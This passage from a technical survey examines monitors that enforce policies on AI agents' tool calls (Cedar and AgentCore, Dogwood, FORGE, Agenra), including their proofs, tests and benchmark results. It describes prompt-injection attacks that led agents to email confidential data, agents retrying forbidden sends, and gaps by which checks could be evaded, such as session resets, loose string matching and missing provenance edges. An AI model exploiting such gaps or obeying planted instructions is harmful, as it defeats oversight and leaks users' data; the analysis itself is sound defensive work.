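)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&     // the token contains a username
  principal.getTag("username")        // and that username is refund-agent
    == "refund-agent" &&
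  context.input.amount < 500          // and the amount is below 500
};
```

Every Cedar policy begins with its effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope follows in round brackets and specifies who is asking, for which operation and on which object. Any further conditions come last.

AWS's *Policy Overview* explains that the gateway gets the facts for a decision from two places. The caller's login token supplies the principal and its tags, such as the username. The model's tool call supplies the name of the action and everything under `context.input`, here the order number and the amount. A tool call for a $450 refund made as `refund-agent` meets every condition in the policy.

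A deployment usually has many policies. If Permits(*r*) and Forbids(*r*) are the sets of permit and forbid policies that a request *r* satisfies, Cedar decides as follows:

*r* is allowed ⇔ Permits(*r*) ≠ ∅ and Forbids(*r*) = ∅.

Cedar uses default deny, so it refuses any request that no policy permits. One satisfied forbid policy also overrides any number of permits. If the shop forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, a colleague who later writes a very broad permit can't accidentally lift that restriction.

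Cedar handles errors less cautiously. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes a type error, for instance by reading a field that the request lacks. Ignoring a permit policy can only cause a refusal, but ignoring a forbid policy lifts a prohibition. Suppose the shop's rule against refunds above $500 misspells `context.input.amount` as `context.input.amout`. The rule would cause an error on every call, so Cedar would ignore it, and a broad permit would let a $900 refund through. A misnamed argument disabled NOMOS's rule for `send_email` in much the same way.

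Cedar protects against this with a validator, which checks policies against a schema before deployment. The schema lists the types of users and objects, the available actions and the form of each request. A policy that passes can't cause a type error, provided requests conform to the schema.

### Proofs about a model and tests of the code

Cedar's evaluation rule fits on one line, but the program that applies it has thousands of lines, so Disselkoen and colleagues wrote Cedar's main components twice, in a process they call verification-guided development. One version is an executable model in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The other is the production code, written in Rust, which decides real requests.

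They proved seven properties of the Lean model. Four concern decisions: a request that satisfies any forbid policy is denied, a request that satisfies no permit policy is denied, every allowed request satisfies at least one permit policy, and the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. The other three are that Cedar can skip irrelevant policies without changing the decision, that a validated policy never causes a type error, and that every function terminates.

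The Lean model of Cedar's decision-making parts is 897 lines long, compared with 4,877 lines of Rust. At that size, the model comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. But Cedar runs the Rust code, and no proof connects that code to the model.

The team uses differential random testing, which gives the same randomly generated input to the Lean model and the Rust code. Any difference in their output reveals a bug. The generator creates a schema, then data that fit the schema, and then policies and requests that refer to those data. If it created each part independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. The team runs each test for six hours a day, which produces millions of inputs for most tests.

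Some parts of Cedar, such as the parser that reads policy text, have no Lean model. For these the team tests properties of the Rust code directly. Disselkoen and colleagues report the following bugs:

| Component | Found while writing proofs | Found by testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluator and authoriser | 0 | 6 |
| Validator | 4 | 7 |
| Parser and printer | no model | 6 |
| Formatter | no model | 2 |
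| **Total** | **4** | **21** |

One of the four bugs found through the proofs could have made the validator run forever, and the team thinks it would have been hard to find by testing. The team found the other three while trying to prove that validated policies never cause type errors.

The six bugs in the evaluator and authoriser matter most for an agent's monitor, because those components decide whether a call goes ahead. A proof about the Lean model could not have found a mistake that existed only in the Rust code. One bug that differential testing exposed was in an outside package for reading IP addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own. The parser tests are weaker. They print a policy as text, parse it and compare the result with the original, so they would miss an error that the printer and parser share.

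The Cedar team considered running Lean code in production but decided against it because few developers know Lean, it lacks useful libraries, and it compiles to C, where a compiler bug could open a security hole. Speed was not a concern, since the Lean authoriser took a median of 6 microseconds in the tests and the Rust version took 10. Agenra, a later system, does run a Lean core in production.

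### Questions for a solver

The validator can tell the shop that a rule refers to real tools and fields. It can't tell whether two versions of the rule allow the same refunds. For questions of this kind, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a symbolic compiler, which translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, the type of program that Progent uses to compare policies. To compare policy sets *P* and *Q*, the solver searches for a request *r* and a set of stored data *E* for which

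*P* allows *r* given *E*, and *Q* does not, or the reverse.

The two policy sets are equivalent if they give the same decision for every possible request. If the solver finds a request on which they differ, the tool presents it as an example. If the only difference is that one set uses `amount < 500` and the other uses `amount <= 500`, the example would be a refund of exactly $500.

The paper uses a to-do list application as an example. One rule lets every user create lists and see which lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer merges the two into a single rule that excludes interns. The solver finds an intern who could see his own lists before the change and now can't. Across the paper's example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

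This works because Cedar leaves out features such as general loops that would make analysis difficult. The translation is sound, so if the solver finds no difference, there is none. It is also complete, so every difference the solver finds is real, and decidable, so the solver can in principle always reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues list a verified symbolic compiler among their contributions, but Disselkoen and colleagues, also in 2024, describe its Lean model as unfinished.

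A proof of the compiler covers only the step from Cedar to formulas. It doesn't show that the solver is free of bugs or that the data given to Cedar at run time are true. The solver also can't compare a policy with the natural-language sentence it came from, because it can only compare formulas.

### From a sentence to a deployed policy

Amazon now uses the Cedar tools described in these papers in its products for agents. AgentCore Policy left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The solver-based checks, which AWS calls Cedar Analysis, are also available as an open-source command-line tool.

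An administrator can write Cedar directly or describe a rule in English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains what happens to an English description:

1. A language model translates it into Cedar.
2. A program builds a schema from the tools' own descriptions, and the validator checks that the policy uses real tools and parameters.
3. Cedar Analysis looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions.
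4. Any errors guide a correction of the draft.

The blog post gives an example of each kind of error. One policy permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum. No customer can satisfy it, because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". Another permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

When the administrator attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks them together. In AWS's example, one policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund the first was meant to permit. The service then rejects the change and describes the problem.

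The analysis can also report how an edit changes what the agent may do. One of AWS's policies withholds the bulk discount from limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits this to orders of more than 200 items. Someone who orders 73 limited-edition items can now get the discount, so Cedar Analysis labels the new version "more permissive", even though the added condition makes it look stricter.

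AWS says that this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies, but gives no figures. NOMOS reports how often a model's drafts contain structural defects, but no comparable figure shows how many mistakes remain after Cedar's checks.

### Valid policies that say the wrong thing

These checks would not catch the mistake if a model applied the shop's limit to each call when the shop meant it for the whole order. A policy with the condition `context.input.amount <= 500` would pass because it refers to a real tool and parameter, some refunds meet the condition and others don't, and the policy doesn't conflict with anything.

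Units can cause the same trouble. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that "$2,500" in a document and the number in the tool's `amount` field have to be in the same unit. If the shop's tool takes amounts in cents, `amount <= 500` limits refunds to $5, and customers will soon complain. If the tool takes dollars but the model writes the limit in cents, as 50000, the tool can refund up to $50,000, and no customer complaints will reveal the mistake.

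One of the guide's own translations has a subtler problem. A bank's policy lets staff issue refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and the service turns this into a permit with two conditions. If that is the only permit for refunds, default deny makes it equivalent to the bank's policy. But Cedar allows a request if any permit is satisfied, so if someone later adds a permit for the night team and leaves out the amount condition, the $2,500 limit won't apply to that team. A forbid on refunds above $2,500 would have kept the limit in place. Cedar Analysis would report that the new policy set is more permissive, but anyone adding a permit expects that, so the lost limit would be easy to overlook.

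The guide says that validation does not confirm that a policy means what its author intended. The output shows each policy next to the sentence it came from, so that a person can compare them. It also lists the rules that could not be translated, such as a requirement to use sound professional judgement. That list is valuable because NOMOS gives no warning at run time when its compiler has missed a clause.

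AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a stronger claim when he introduced AWS Greenlight, a newer service for governing agents. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes him as saying that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". Logic can prove that the gateway applies a rule correctly, but misinterpretation happens earlier, when a person or program turns an intention into that rule. The guide's more modest statement is therefore the accurate one.

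Greenlight, which was in preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a policy change would block before accepting it. Yu and colleagues found a reversed telecom rule by replaying recorded calls in a similar way. This kind of check is good at exposing rules that block too much, but it can miss rules that allow too much, because they block few of the recorded calls.

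### Ten refunds of $499

Even a perfectly translated Cedar rule has a limit. Cedar considers one request at a time and gives the same request the same answer, whatever happened before. Suppose that a customer persuades the shop's agent to issue ten refunds of $499 on one expensive order. Each request satisfies `amount < 500`, and the customer receives

10 × $499 = $4,990.

A rule that limits each call to *L* allows a total of up to *n* × *L* over *n* calls, and it doesn't limit *n*. When Amazon launched AgentCore Policy, it gave the example of a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. That rule also doesn't limit the number of refunds, or their total.

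In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions on past events to Cedar. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the service keeps a history for each session, which is a series of calls that share an identifier. A rule can depend on whether an event happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, or what the amounts add up to. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), an interpreter works out the result from the history and puts it in a field of the request, and Cedar then makes its decision as usual.

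The shop could adapt a budget rule from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* to limit the total for each order:

```
forbid (principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long). (
    (sum r for (r: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 24h (        // look back over one day
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund"::request{
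          eventResource: resource,
          input.orderId: context.input.orderId,   // same order
          input.amount: r          // add up these amounts
        } && tp(t))
    )) == spent && spent > 500     // block if the total is too high
  )
};
```

The sum includes the current request. The rule doesn't block the first refund, which brings the total to $499, but it blocks the second, which would bring the total to $998. The shop still needs a permit policy for refunds, because a forbid policy never grants permission.

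### Requests, responses and denied attempts

The word `request` in this rule matters because Dogwood records a request event when the agent makes an authorised call, but a response event only when the tool succeeds. InfoQ retells AWS's example of a policy that caps total transfers at $5,000. An agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the policy adds up responses, it allows all three, because none has finished and the total is still zero. If it adds up requests, it blocks the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

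Counting requests can also block too much, because a refund that fails at the payment service still counts against the budget. AWS's documents disagree about whether refunds denied by the policy count too. The developer guide says that a denied call produces an error event, which a sum over requests would leave out. The authoring guide says that such a sum includes every attempt, even denied ones. Suppose the agent has refunded $499, has then had a $300 refund denied, and now proposes a $1 refund. Under the developer guide's account, the total is $500 and the refund goes through, but under the authoring guide's, the total is $800 and the rule blocks it. The shop would have to test which guide is right.

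A rule that requires an earlier step should check for a response instead, because asking for approval is different from receiving it. One of AWS's policies permits a sale of shares only if an approval tool returned `approved: true` within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. The administrator must also permit the approval tool. Otherwise the gateway denies every request for approval, no approval enters the history, and the sale stays blocked. NOMOS found the same deadlock in its retail rules, but here it spans two policies. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support conditions on past events, so it can't help find this deadlock.

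The opposite mistake, permitting too much, is more dangerous. In the authoring guide, "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" becomes a permit that requires verification, while a spending cap on transfers becomes a forbid. The developer guide advises pairing such a forbid with a permit for the same tool. If the administrator does this with an unconditional permit for transfers, the agent can transfer money for a caller whose identity hasn't been verified.

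### Where the running total starts again

Dogwood's totals cover a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS therefore warns that such limits are "not a security control against a determined caller", who can reset the totals by starting a new session. The customer may not need technical skill to do this. If the shop's software opens a new session for each conversation, ten conversations can produce ten refunds of $499, for a total of $4,990 again.

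The history can also restart by accident. When an administrator adds or changes a policy with conditions on past events, AWS ends the active sessions because their histories no longer fit the rules. The next session starts with an empty history, so tightening a budget midday also resets everyone's usage to zero.

Each condition can look back at most 24 hours. An agent that issues one refund every 25 hours would stay within the shop's rule even if the session never ended. The shop would do better to have the payment service, which handles every refund, keep a running total for each order. Dogwood is still useful for stopping an agent from repeating a payment by mistake within one conversation.

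### What the gateway takes on trust

The proofs about Cedar and the solver's answers cover only what happens once a request reaches the policy engine. Several other parts of the installation also have to work, and the shop has to check those itself.

The first is the source of each fact. AWS notes that the model can't alter a claim in the login token, but that tool arguments come from the model. The 90-day refund rule in the same blog post reads `context.input.orderDate`, which is one of those arguments. If the model enters last week's date for a year-old order, the rule passes, so the refund tool would have to look up the real date. The token in the refund policy above identifies `refund-agent`, not the customer in the conversation, so the policy can't enforce the "own order" part of the shop's rule. Dogwood could help by permitting a refund only if an earlier look-up returned that order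 for that customer, provided that the customer's identity came from the token.

A fact can also come from a classifier. Dogwood policies can call Amazon's content checks and compare the reported confidence with a threshold, for example to reject a dispute form that seems to contain a Social Security number. The classifier's score can be wrong even though the comparison is deterministic.

Tool schemas come from the tools' own descriptions. They help the validator catch misspelt names. For example, AWS's documents write the refund action with two underscores in one place and three in another, and the validator should reject whichever version doesn't match the installed tool. But a schema only describes the form of a call, so it would not reveal an update that makes the refund tool send vouchers.

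If the shop runs its own code to translate requests or add data to them before the policy check, that code is part of the trusted computing base, because Cedar evaluates whatever the code passes on. If the code mistakenly replaced one customer's identifier with another's, Cedar would apply the policy correctly but to the wrong customer.

The gateway also has two enforcement modes. In `ENFORCE` it blocks calls that the policies deny, while in `LOG_ONLY` it records the decision and lets the call through. `LOG_ONLY` is useful for trying out a new policy, but if an engineer forgets to switch back, refunds that the policies deny will still go through, even though the logs correctly record the denials.

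Finally, the agent must have no other way to reach the payment service, because AWS says that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. Rules about past events also depend on a token that AWS uses to connect calls within a session. The token has to be passed along the whole chain of requests. Amazon's components do this automatically within one account and region, but if the shop adds its own component to the chain, it has to write code to forward the token.

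Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, is meant to close other routes for agents that run on a developer's computer. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that the operating system confines the agent, so that its commands, code, tool calls and network traffic must pass Dogwood checks. For configured services, the agent holds a placeholder instead of the real key, and the gateway inserts the key as the request leaves. An agent that printed all its settings would therefore find nothing it could use to call the payment service directly.

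This protection requires more trusted code, including interpreters for shell commands and Python. Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who described the design, acknowledges that bugs in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. The developer's configuration can also let the agent bypass it. If the configuration gives the agent direct access to a folder, the operating system still enforces the folder's boundary, but the policy engine doesn't check reads and writes inside it. A rule that blocks network traffic after the agent has read customer data won't take effect if the agent reads the data from that folder.

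## FORGE and the facts a policy is judged on

A rule about what an agent has already read works only if there is a record of what it read. FORGE is a monitor for such rules. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and elsewhere first circulated it in February 2026 as PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, and have since revised the system and the paper.

The current version, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, points out that the call to an email tool isn't enough to tell whether the email is safe. The call may be harmless if the text draws only on a public document, but it may be a leak if an outsider's document and a confidential file both influenced the text. FORGE therefore records which events may have influenced which others, and evaluates the policy against that record before each action.

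### Facts, rules and recursion

FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog program starts with facts, such as `Manages(ana, ben)`, and derives new facts from rules. In a rule, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Supervises(x, y) :- Manages(x, y).
Supervises(x, y) :- Manages(x, z), Supervises(z, y).
```

Under the first rule, Ana supervises Ben because she manages him. The second rule is recursive, meaning it uses the predicate it defines. If Ben supervises Carla, Ana supervises her too. The Datalog engine applies the rules until they yield no new facts. The FORGE team uses these rules in a policy for an agent that submits requests to the US Food and Drug Administration. A supervisor of the requester must approve each request. That supervisor may be any number of levels above the requester, so without recursion the policy would need a separate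 rule for every number of levels.

Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. If the database doesn't contain or imply that Ana supervises Dev, FORGE evaluates the policy as if she doesn't. Rules can use `not`, for example to deny a protected call when no approval is recorded. FORGE excludes definitions that depend on themselves through `not`, so every evaluation ends with a single answer.

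### One missing edge

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to send an email. The monitor has these facts (the comments are added here):

```
UntrustedInput(v3).    // v3: the vendor's document
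SensitiveInput(v5).    // v5: the confidential file
ExternalSend(v6).      // v6: the proposed email
DependsOn(v6, v3).     // the document may have influenced the email
DependsOn(v6, v5).     // so may the file
```

The policy has five rules, shown here with different variable names and added comments:

```
// Untrusted input is tainted, and so is whatever depends on it.
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
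Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

// Secrets spread in the same way.
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

// Block an external send that has both labels.
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The document v3 is untrusted, so it is tainted, and the email v6 is tainted because it depends on v3. In the same way, v6 inherits `HasSecret` from v5. Since v6 is also an external send, the last rule derives `Deny(v6)` and FORGE blocks the email.

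If the fact `DependsOn(v6, v5)`, one edge in the graph of events, is removed, no rule can pass `HasSecret` from v5 to v6. The agent has still read the file, and the email may still contain its contents. But under the closed-world assumption `HasSecret(v6)` is now false, so `Deny(v6)` doesn't follow. When a policy derives neither `Deny` nor `Allow`, FORGE applies the deployment's default. A policy that only lists what to block needs a default of allowing everything else, so the email goes out. The five rules are unchanged, and someone reviewing them would find no mistake.

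Default deny would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the author instead permits external emails with the rule `Allow(a) :- ExternalSend(a), not HasSecret(a)`. Without the edge, `not HasSecret(v6)` is true and the rule permits the leak. A rule that requires a recorded approval is safer because a missing record leads to a refusal, as with the preconditions in NOMOS.

### What the guarantee assumes

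The FORGE team treats the agent, the documents it reads and the output of untrusted tools as potentially hostile. One version of the paper states what the monitor guarantees in these conditions. Let *G* be the event graph when the agent proposes action *v*, let *E*(*G*, *v*) be the facts that the deployment supplies, and let σ* be the facts that are actually true under their intended meanings. The theorem has two assumptions about the facts that can affect the verdict:

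- **Soundness:** every such fact that the deployment supplies is true.
- **Sufficiency:** the deployment supplies every such fact that is true.

If both hold, policy *P* gives the same verdict on the supplied facts as it would on the true ones:

authorize*ₚ*(*E*(*G*, *v*), *v*) = authorize*ₚ*(σ*, *v*).

The proof is short because the two sets of facts agree on everything the verdict depends on. If the monitor also receives every action before that action takes effect, no action that the policy would deny on the true facts can take effect. The theorem doesn't cover the case of the missing edge, which violates sufficiency.

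The deployment must therefore ensure complete mediation and supply facts that describe events faithfully. The theorem takes the policy as given, and the paper assumes that the policy expresses what the user wants.

### How FORGE intercepts actions and records events

To meet the first obligation, FORGE replaces the function an agent framework uses to call its tools. The replacement checks each call with the monitor and runs the tool only if the monitor allows it. FORGE does this for several frameworks, including LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, so developers don't have to change each agent. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code might send a request directly. FORGE doesn't cover raw network sockets. If an agent can run a program that opens one, the deployment needs some other barrier, such as confinement by the operating system.

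A second group of wrappers records events from the methods that produce messages: calls to the language model, messages between agents, tool results and messages from users. Each message gets an identifier when it is created. When the model replies, the wrapper looks up the identifiers of everything in the conversation history and adds an edge from each one to the reply. The wrapper doesn't use the model's output to decide which edges to add, so a claim in the reply that a document was ignored doesn't remove that document's edge.

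A verdict based on an old copy of the graph could miss the latest file read, so FORGE gives each update a sequence number and attaches the relevant number to each request for a verdict. The policy engine waits until its copy of the graph includes every update up to that number.

These mechanisms give good reason to believe that every recorded event really happened. The case for sufficiency holds only if the wrapped methods include every method that produces a relevant message, and whoever connects FORGE to a framework has to establish that they do. The paper describes a situation in which this condition fails, where a method starts several tasks at once and the tasks send messages that no wrapper covers. If the monitor has to decide on an action while the method is still running, the graph may lack relevant events or edges.

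The graph can also contain edges that overstate influence, because everything in the conversation history counts as an influence on the model's reply, whether or not the model used it. Once an agent has read both the vendor's document and the confidential file, the five rules block any external email from that conversation, even one that only says the office is closed on Monday. FORGE accepts this over-refusal because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used.

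### Facts from scanners and other models

Some facts come from outside the event graph. The deployer has to specify which files are confidential and which users hold which roles, and FORGE can't detect incorrect labels. Other facts come from software that examines text.

The team applied FORGE to GitHub Copilot's coding agent. The agent can push code to a shared repository only if a passing security scan has followed every edit. A scan counts for an edit only if it depends on that edit in the event graph, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing afterwards. In the paper's demonstration, the agent wrote a search feature vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a search box. FORGE blocked the push. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and could push only after fixing the code and passing the scans.

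The printed rule treats a scan as passed if its result contains the letters `PASS`, so a failed report that quoted a line containing `DB_PASSWORD` would also count as passed. The monitor recognises a push by the text `git push`, so it would miss `git -C app push`, which does the same job. A deployment could fix both problems with stricter tests. Until it did, the Datalog engine would apply its rules correctly, but to facts that were false or incomplete.

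In another deployment, a language model supplies one of the facts. Alex has several agents, and the one that deals with his manager asks his personal agent whether he is free that week. The policy allows the answer to include times but not reasons. The personal agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. The language model flags the reasons, so FORGE blocks the draft, and the second attempt gives only the times.

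FORGE acknowledges that if the checking model missed a cleverly worded reference to the doctor, the miss would breach privacy. It does not establish how often this would happen under attack. The theorem could still hold after such a miss, because it lets a deployment define a fact as whatever a classifier reports. "Contains no reasons" would then mean only that the model found none, so the verdict would be correct by definition.

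FORGE reduces the classifier's answer to true or false, and the team leaves handling uncertainty to future work. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* also turns an agent's history into a Datalog program, but it gives the starting facts probabilities and replaces each logical step with an equation, so an uncertain label doesn't have to be treated as certain.

### From prose to Datalog

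FORGE can use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog. The model receives the prose and a list of the available predicates, and it labels each rule with the clauses it came from. The translation has no formal guarantee, so the model may omit a clause, invent a rule or distort a condition. FORGE checks for these errors with tests of coverage and faithfulness. One version of the paper defines both tests formally, using the term "entailment" for faithfulness. Let *N* be the prose, *P* the Datalog policy and src(*r*) the clauses that rule *r* cites.

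- **Coverage:** for every clause *c* in *N*, some rule *r* in *P* has *c* ∈ src(*r*).
- **Entailment:** for every rule *r* in *P*, src(*r*) entails the condition that *r* encodes.

A translation can pass both checks and still omit part of a requirement. For example, one sentence in the shop's policy lets the agent refund up to $500 on the customer's own order. A translator might turn it into only a rule that denies refunds above $500. That rule cites the sentence, so the sentence counts as covered, and the sentence entails the rule. But nothing stops the agent from refunding somebody else's order. The coverage check would find the gap only if the translator had first split the sentence into two requirements.

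Another FORGE analysis could expose the mistake by working backwards from a verdict to list all the conditions under which a policy allows an action. If the list for refunds includes the amount but not the owner of the order, a shop manager can see what is missing without knowing Datalog. Other analyses check for contradictory and redundant rules. The policy's author then corrects the translation, or rewrites the prose if that caused the problem, and repeats the process.

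These analyses are weaker than Cedar's. No algorithm can always decide whether one recursive Datalog policy allows everything that another does, so FORGE treats recursive predicates as symbols with no internal structure. It can report that the email policy blocks a send when `Tainted` and `HasSecret` are both true, but it can't check whether the rules for `Tainted` track influence correctly, even though it relies on those rules to do so.

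The team's own airline rules show why somebody has to review the result. In the February text, one rule denies any cancellation if the customer booked by accident. Under the current text, an accidental booking isn't enough to justify a cancellation, but the customer may still cancel within 24 hours of booking or under other exceptions. As printed, the February rule would refuse a customer who had booked by mistake an hour earlier.

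The current airline policy still enforces confirmation loosely. It requires the customer's agreement before any change to a reservation, but it accepts a "yes" anywhere in the relevant history, even one about a different reservation. A customer who agreed to one booking would therefore satisfy the confirmation rule for a later cancellation. NOMOS applied the same requirement much more strictly and accepted each confirmation for only one attempt.

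### The tests of February 2026

The February text describes a test of a single attack. An agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a company's conflicts of interest. The file it read ended with a fake system update containing an instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an outside auditor. When the only safeguard was a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials.

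The team then tested three monitored configurations in five trials each, and the plans never leaked. One configuration used rules like the five above. The other two used clearance levels. An agent with top-secret clearance could read the plans but couldn't email anyone with a lower clearance, and an agent with secret clearance couldn't read them. Under all three configurations, the agent also completed a legitimate task, emailing a summary of a quarterly report to a colleague. This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because the colleague was inside the company and a rule about external emails could never have blocked the message.

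The same text reports that FORGE, then still called PCAS, raised average compliance on τ²-bench from 48% to 93%. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper about another system that authorises agents' actions, repeats these figures as policy compliance. But the table behind them counts trials in which the agent completed its task correctly, which were 43 out of 90 without the monitor and 84 out of 90 with it. According to the February text, the six remaining failures were mistakes such as leaving a passenger out of a booking, and none broke a policy. By the team's own account, therefore, compliance was 100% with the monitor, and 93% was the task success rate.

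The 90 trials came from six tasks, which the team chose because each tends to provoke a particular violation. Three models attempted each task five times. In two of the tasks, a customer pressed for a cancellation that the airline's policy didn't allow. Successes on those two tasks rose from 2 of 30 trials to all 30, which accounts for 28 of the 41 additional successes.

The prompts also differed. The agent without the monitor had the written policy in its prompt, while the monitored agent had to learn the rules from the monitor's refusals, which may have made some tasks harder. GPT-5.2's success at booking a flight fell from four trials in five to two in five, although chance could explain a difference that small.

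### The full benchmark and the running cost

The current text replaces the six tasks with all 164 airline and retail tasks, and both agents have the written policy in their prompts:

| | February text | Current text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 6 | 164 |
| Trials without the monitor | 90 | 1,968 |
| Trials with the monitor | 90 | 1,968 |
| Written policy in the monitored agent's prompt | No | Yes |
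| Airline success | 26.7% → 93.3% | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| Retail success | 68.9% → 93.3% | 86.3% → 87.4% |

The current figures are a much better guide to what a company would gain by adding the monitor to an agent that already has the policy. The airline gain is worth having, but the retail gain is small enough to be due to chance. Neither figure is a count of violations, and Yu and colleagues measured those separately for NOMOS.

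The current text compares FORGE with information-flow control, a defence that labels data and restricts where it may go, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attack success rates differed by no more than the normal variation between runs, and the agent with FORGE completed substantially more of its legitimate tasks.

The median running time on AgentDojo rose by about 6%, but the mean rose by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, so a minority of runs must have become much slower. Retries are a likely cause, since the February text attributes most of the delays in its own tests to them. In its merger-plan test, the agent with top-secret clearance tried to send the forbidden email eight times over five trials, and each refusal led to another call to the language model.

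## Agenra and what remains unproved around a verified core

Cedar's proofs concern a model written in Lean, but separate Rust code decides real requests. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that narrows this gap by making its decisions with compiled Lean code. Many of the paper's proofs apply directly to the functions that make the decisions, though some concern separate models of those functions.

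Agenra also has permissions that an agent can use up. For example, a permission might allow one email, and an attempt to send one uses up the permission. Such limits can stop a long series of refunds that are each small enough to be allowed individually. They also make a policy harder to change safely, because an early call may use up a permission that a later call needs.

### From a proposed call to a decision

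A Python program surrounds the Lean core and connects it to the agent and its tools. They divide the work as follows:

1. At the start of a task, Python translates the policy into a form that the core can read.
2. When the model proposes a call, Python identifies the earlier results that its arguments came from and sends this information to the core with the call.
3. The core checks the call against the permissions, the labels on the data and the record of earlier calls.
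4. If the core allows the call, it deducts the permissions used and records the attempt.
5. Python runs the tool and passes the result to the core, which updates its records before the agent can use the result.

Agenra handles one call at a time, so two calls can't both use up the same permission. If a tool fails, Agenra doesn't restore its permission. This is the cautious choice, because an email service might report an error after sending the message.

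In tests on workflows of three to five calls, the Lean version took 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds per workflow, up to twice as long as a version written entirely in Python. Few users would notice the difference, because a language model takes much longer to reply.

### Sending Alice a report

In the main example, an agent has to read a confidential report, prepare a public version and email it to Alice, whose address it must find in a directory. Every result has a label such as Public or Confidential, and anything made from several results takes the strictest of their labels. Only a trusted tool called `Sanitize`, which prepares the public version, can lower a label.

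These lines come from the policy, with comments added:

```
// Only public data may leave.
flow allow publish { to: sink carrying: { sensitivity: == Public } }

// The body of the email must be the output of Sanitize.
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }

// The permitted address is the one the directory returns.
resolve target: Lookup() -> destination

// The agent may send one email, to that address.
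message.send(@target) { args: [recipient, body] }
```

A reviewer must also approve the exact email. With all these rules in place, the monitor decides as follows:

| Proposed email | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any email before the directory lookup | Refuse | No address is permitted yet |
| The public version, to another address | Refuse | The address differs from the directory's |
| The original report, to Alice | Refuse | The report is Confidential |
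| The public version combined with the original | Refuse | The combination is Confidential |
| Unrelated public text, to Alice | Refuse | `Sanitize` didn't produce it |
| The public version, without approval | Refuse | The reviewer hasn't approved this exact email |
| The public version, to Alice, with approval | Allow | Every check passes |
| A second email, even if the first failed | Refuse | The first attempt used up the permission |

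The reviewer's approval can't override the other rules. If the reviewer approves the original report by mistake, its label is still Confidential and the monitor still won't send it.

### The missing origin rule

The first version of this policy had no origin rule. It required the email body to be public but didn't require it to be the report. The agent could therefore send Alice unrelated public text that it had read from an untrusted source during the task.

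When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed a set of captured calls, Agenra allowed five emails of this kind. A simpler guard they had written by hand for the same task blocked all five because it included the missing requirement. With the origin rule added, Agenra blocked them too and still let the agent complete the task in any of the six legitimate orders.

The new rule has a proof that if the core allows an email, the record shows that its body came from `Sanitize`. Identical text from another tool doesn't qualify, because the core checks the text's source, not its content.

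The corrected policy still doesn't specify what `Sanitize` must receive. An agent could therefore pass unrelated text through `Sanitize` and email the output, which would be public and have the required origin. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can't recover a requirement the policy leaves out.

They also tested the first policy on live agents with fixed attacks that tried to make the agent send the original report. Without a guard, an agent running Qwen sent it in 15 of 20 trials. With either Agenra or the handwritten guard, it never did. The attacks still disrupted the agent's work, and it completed only 5 of 20 tasks with or without a guard. These trials are good evidence that Agenra can block such emails, but they don't show that a verified monitor stops more attacks than a careful handwritten check. None of the live attacks exploited the missing origin rule.

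### Failures outside the proofs

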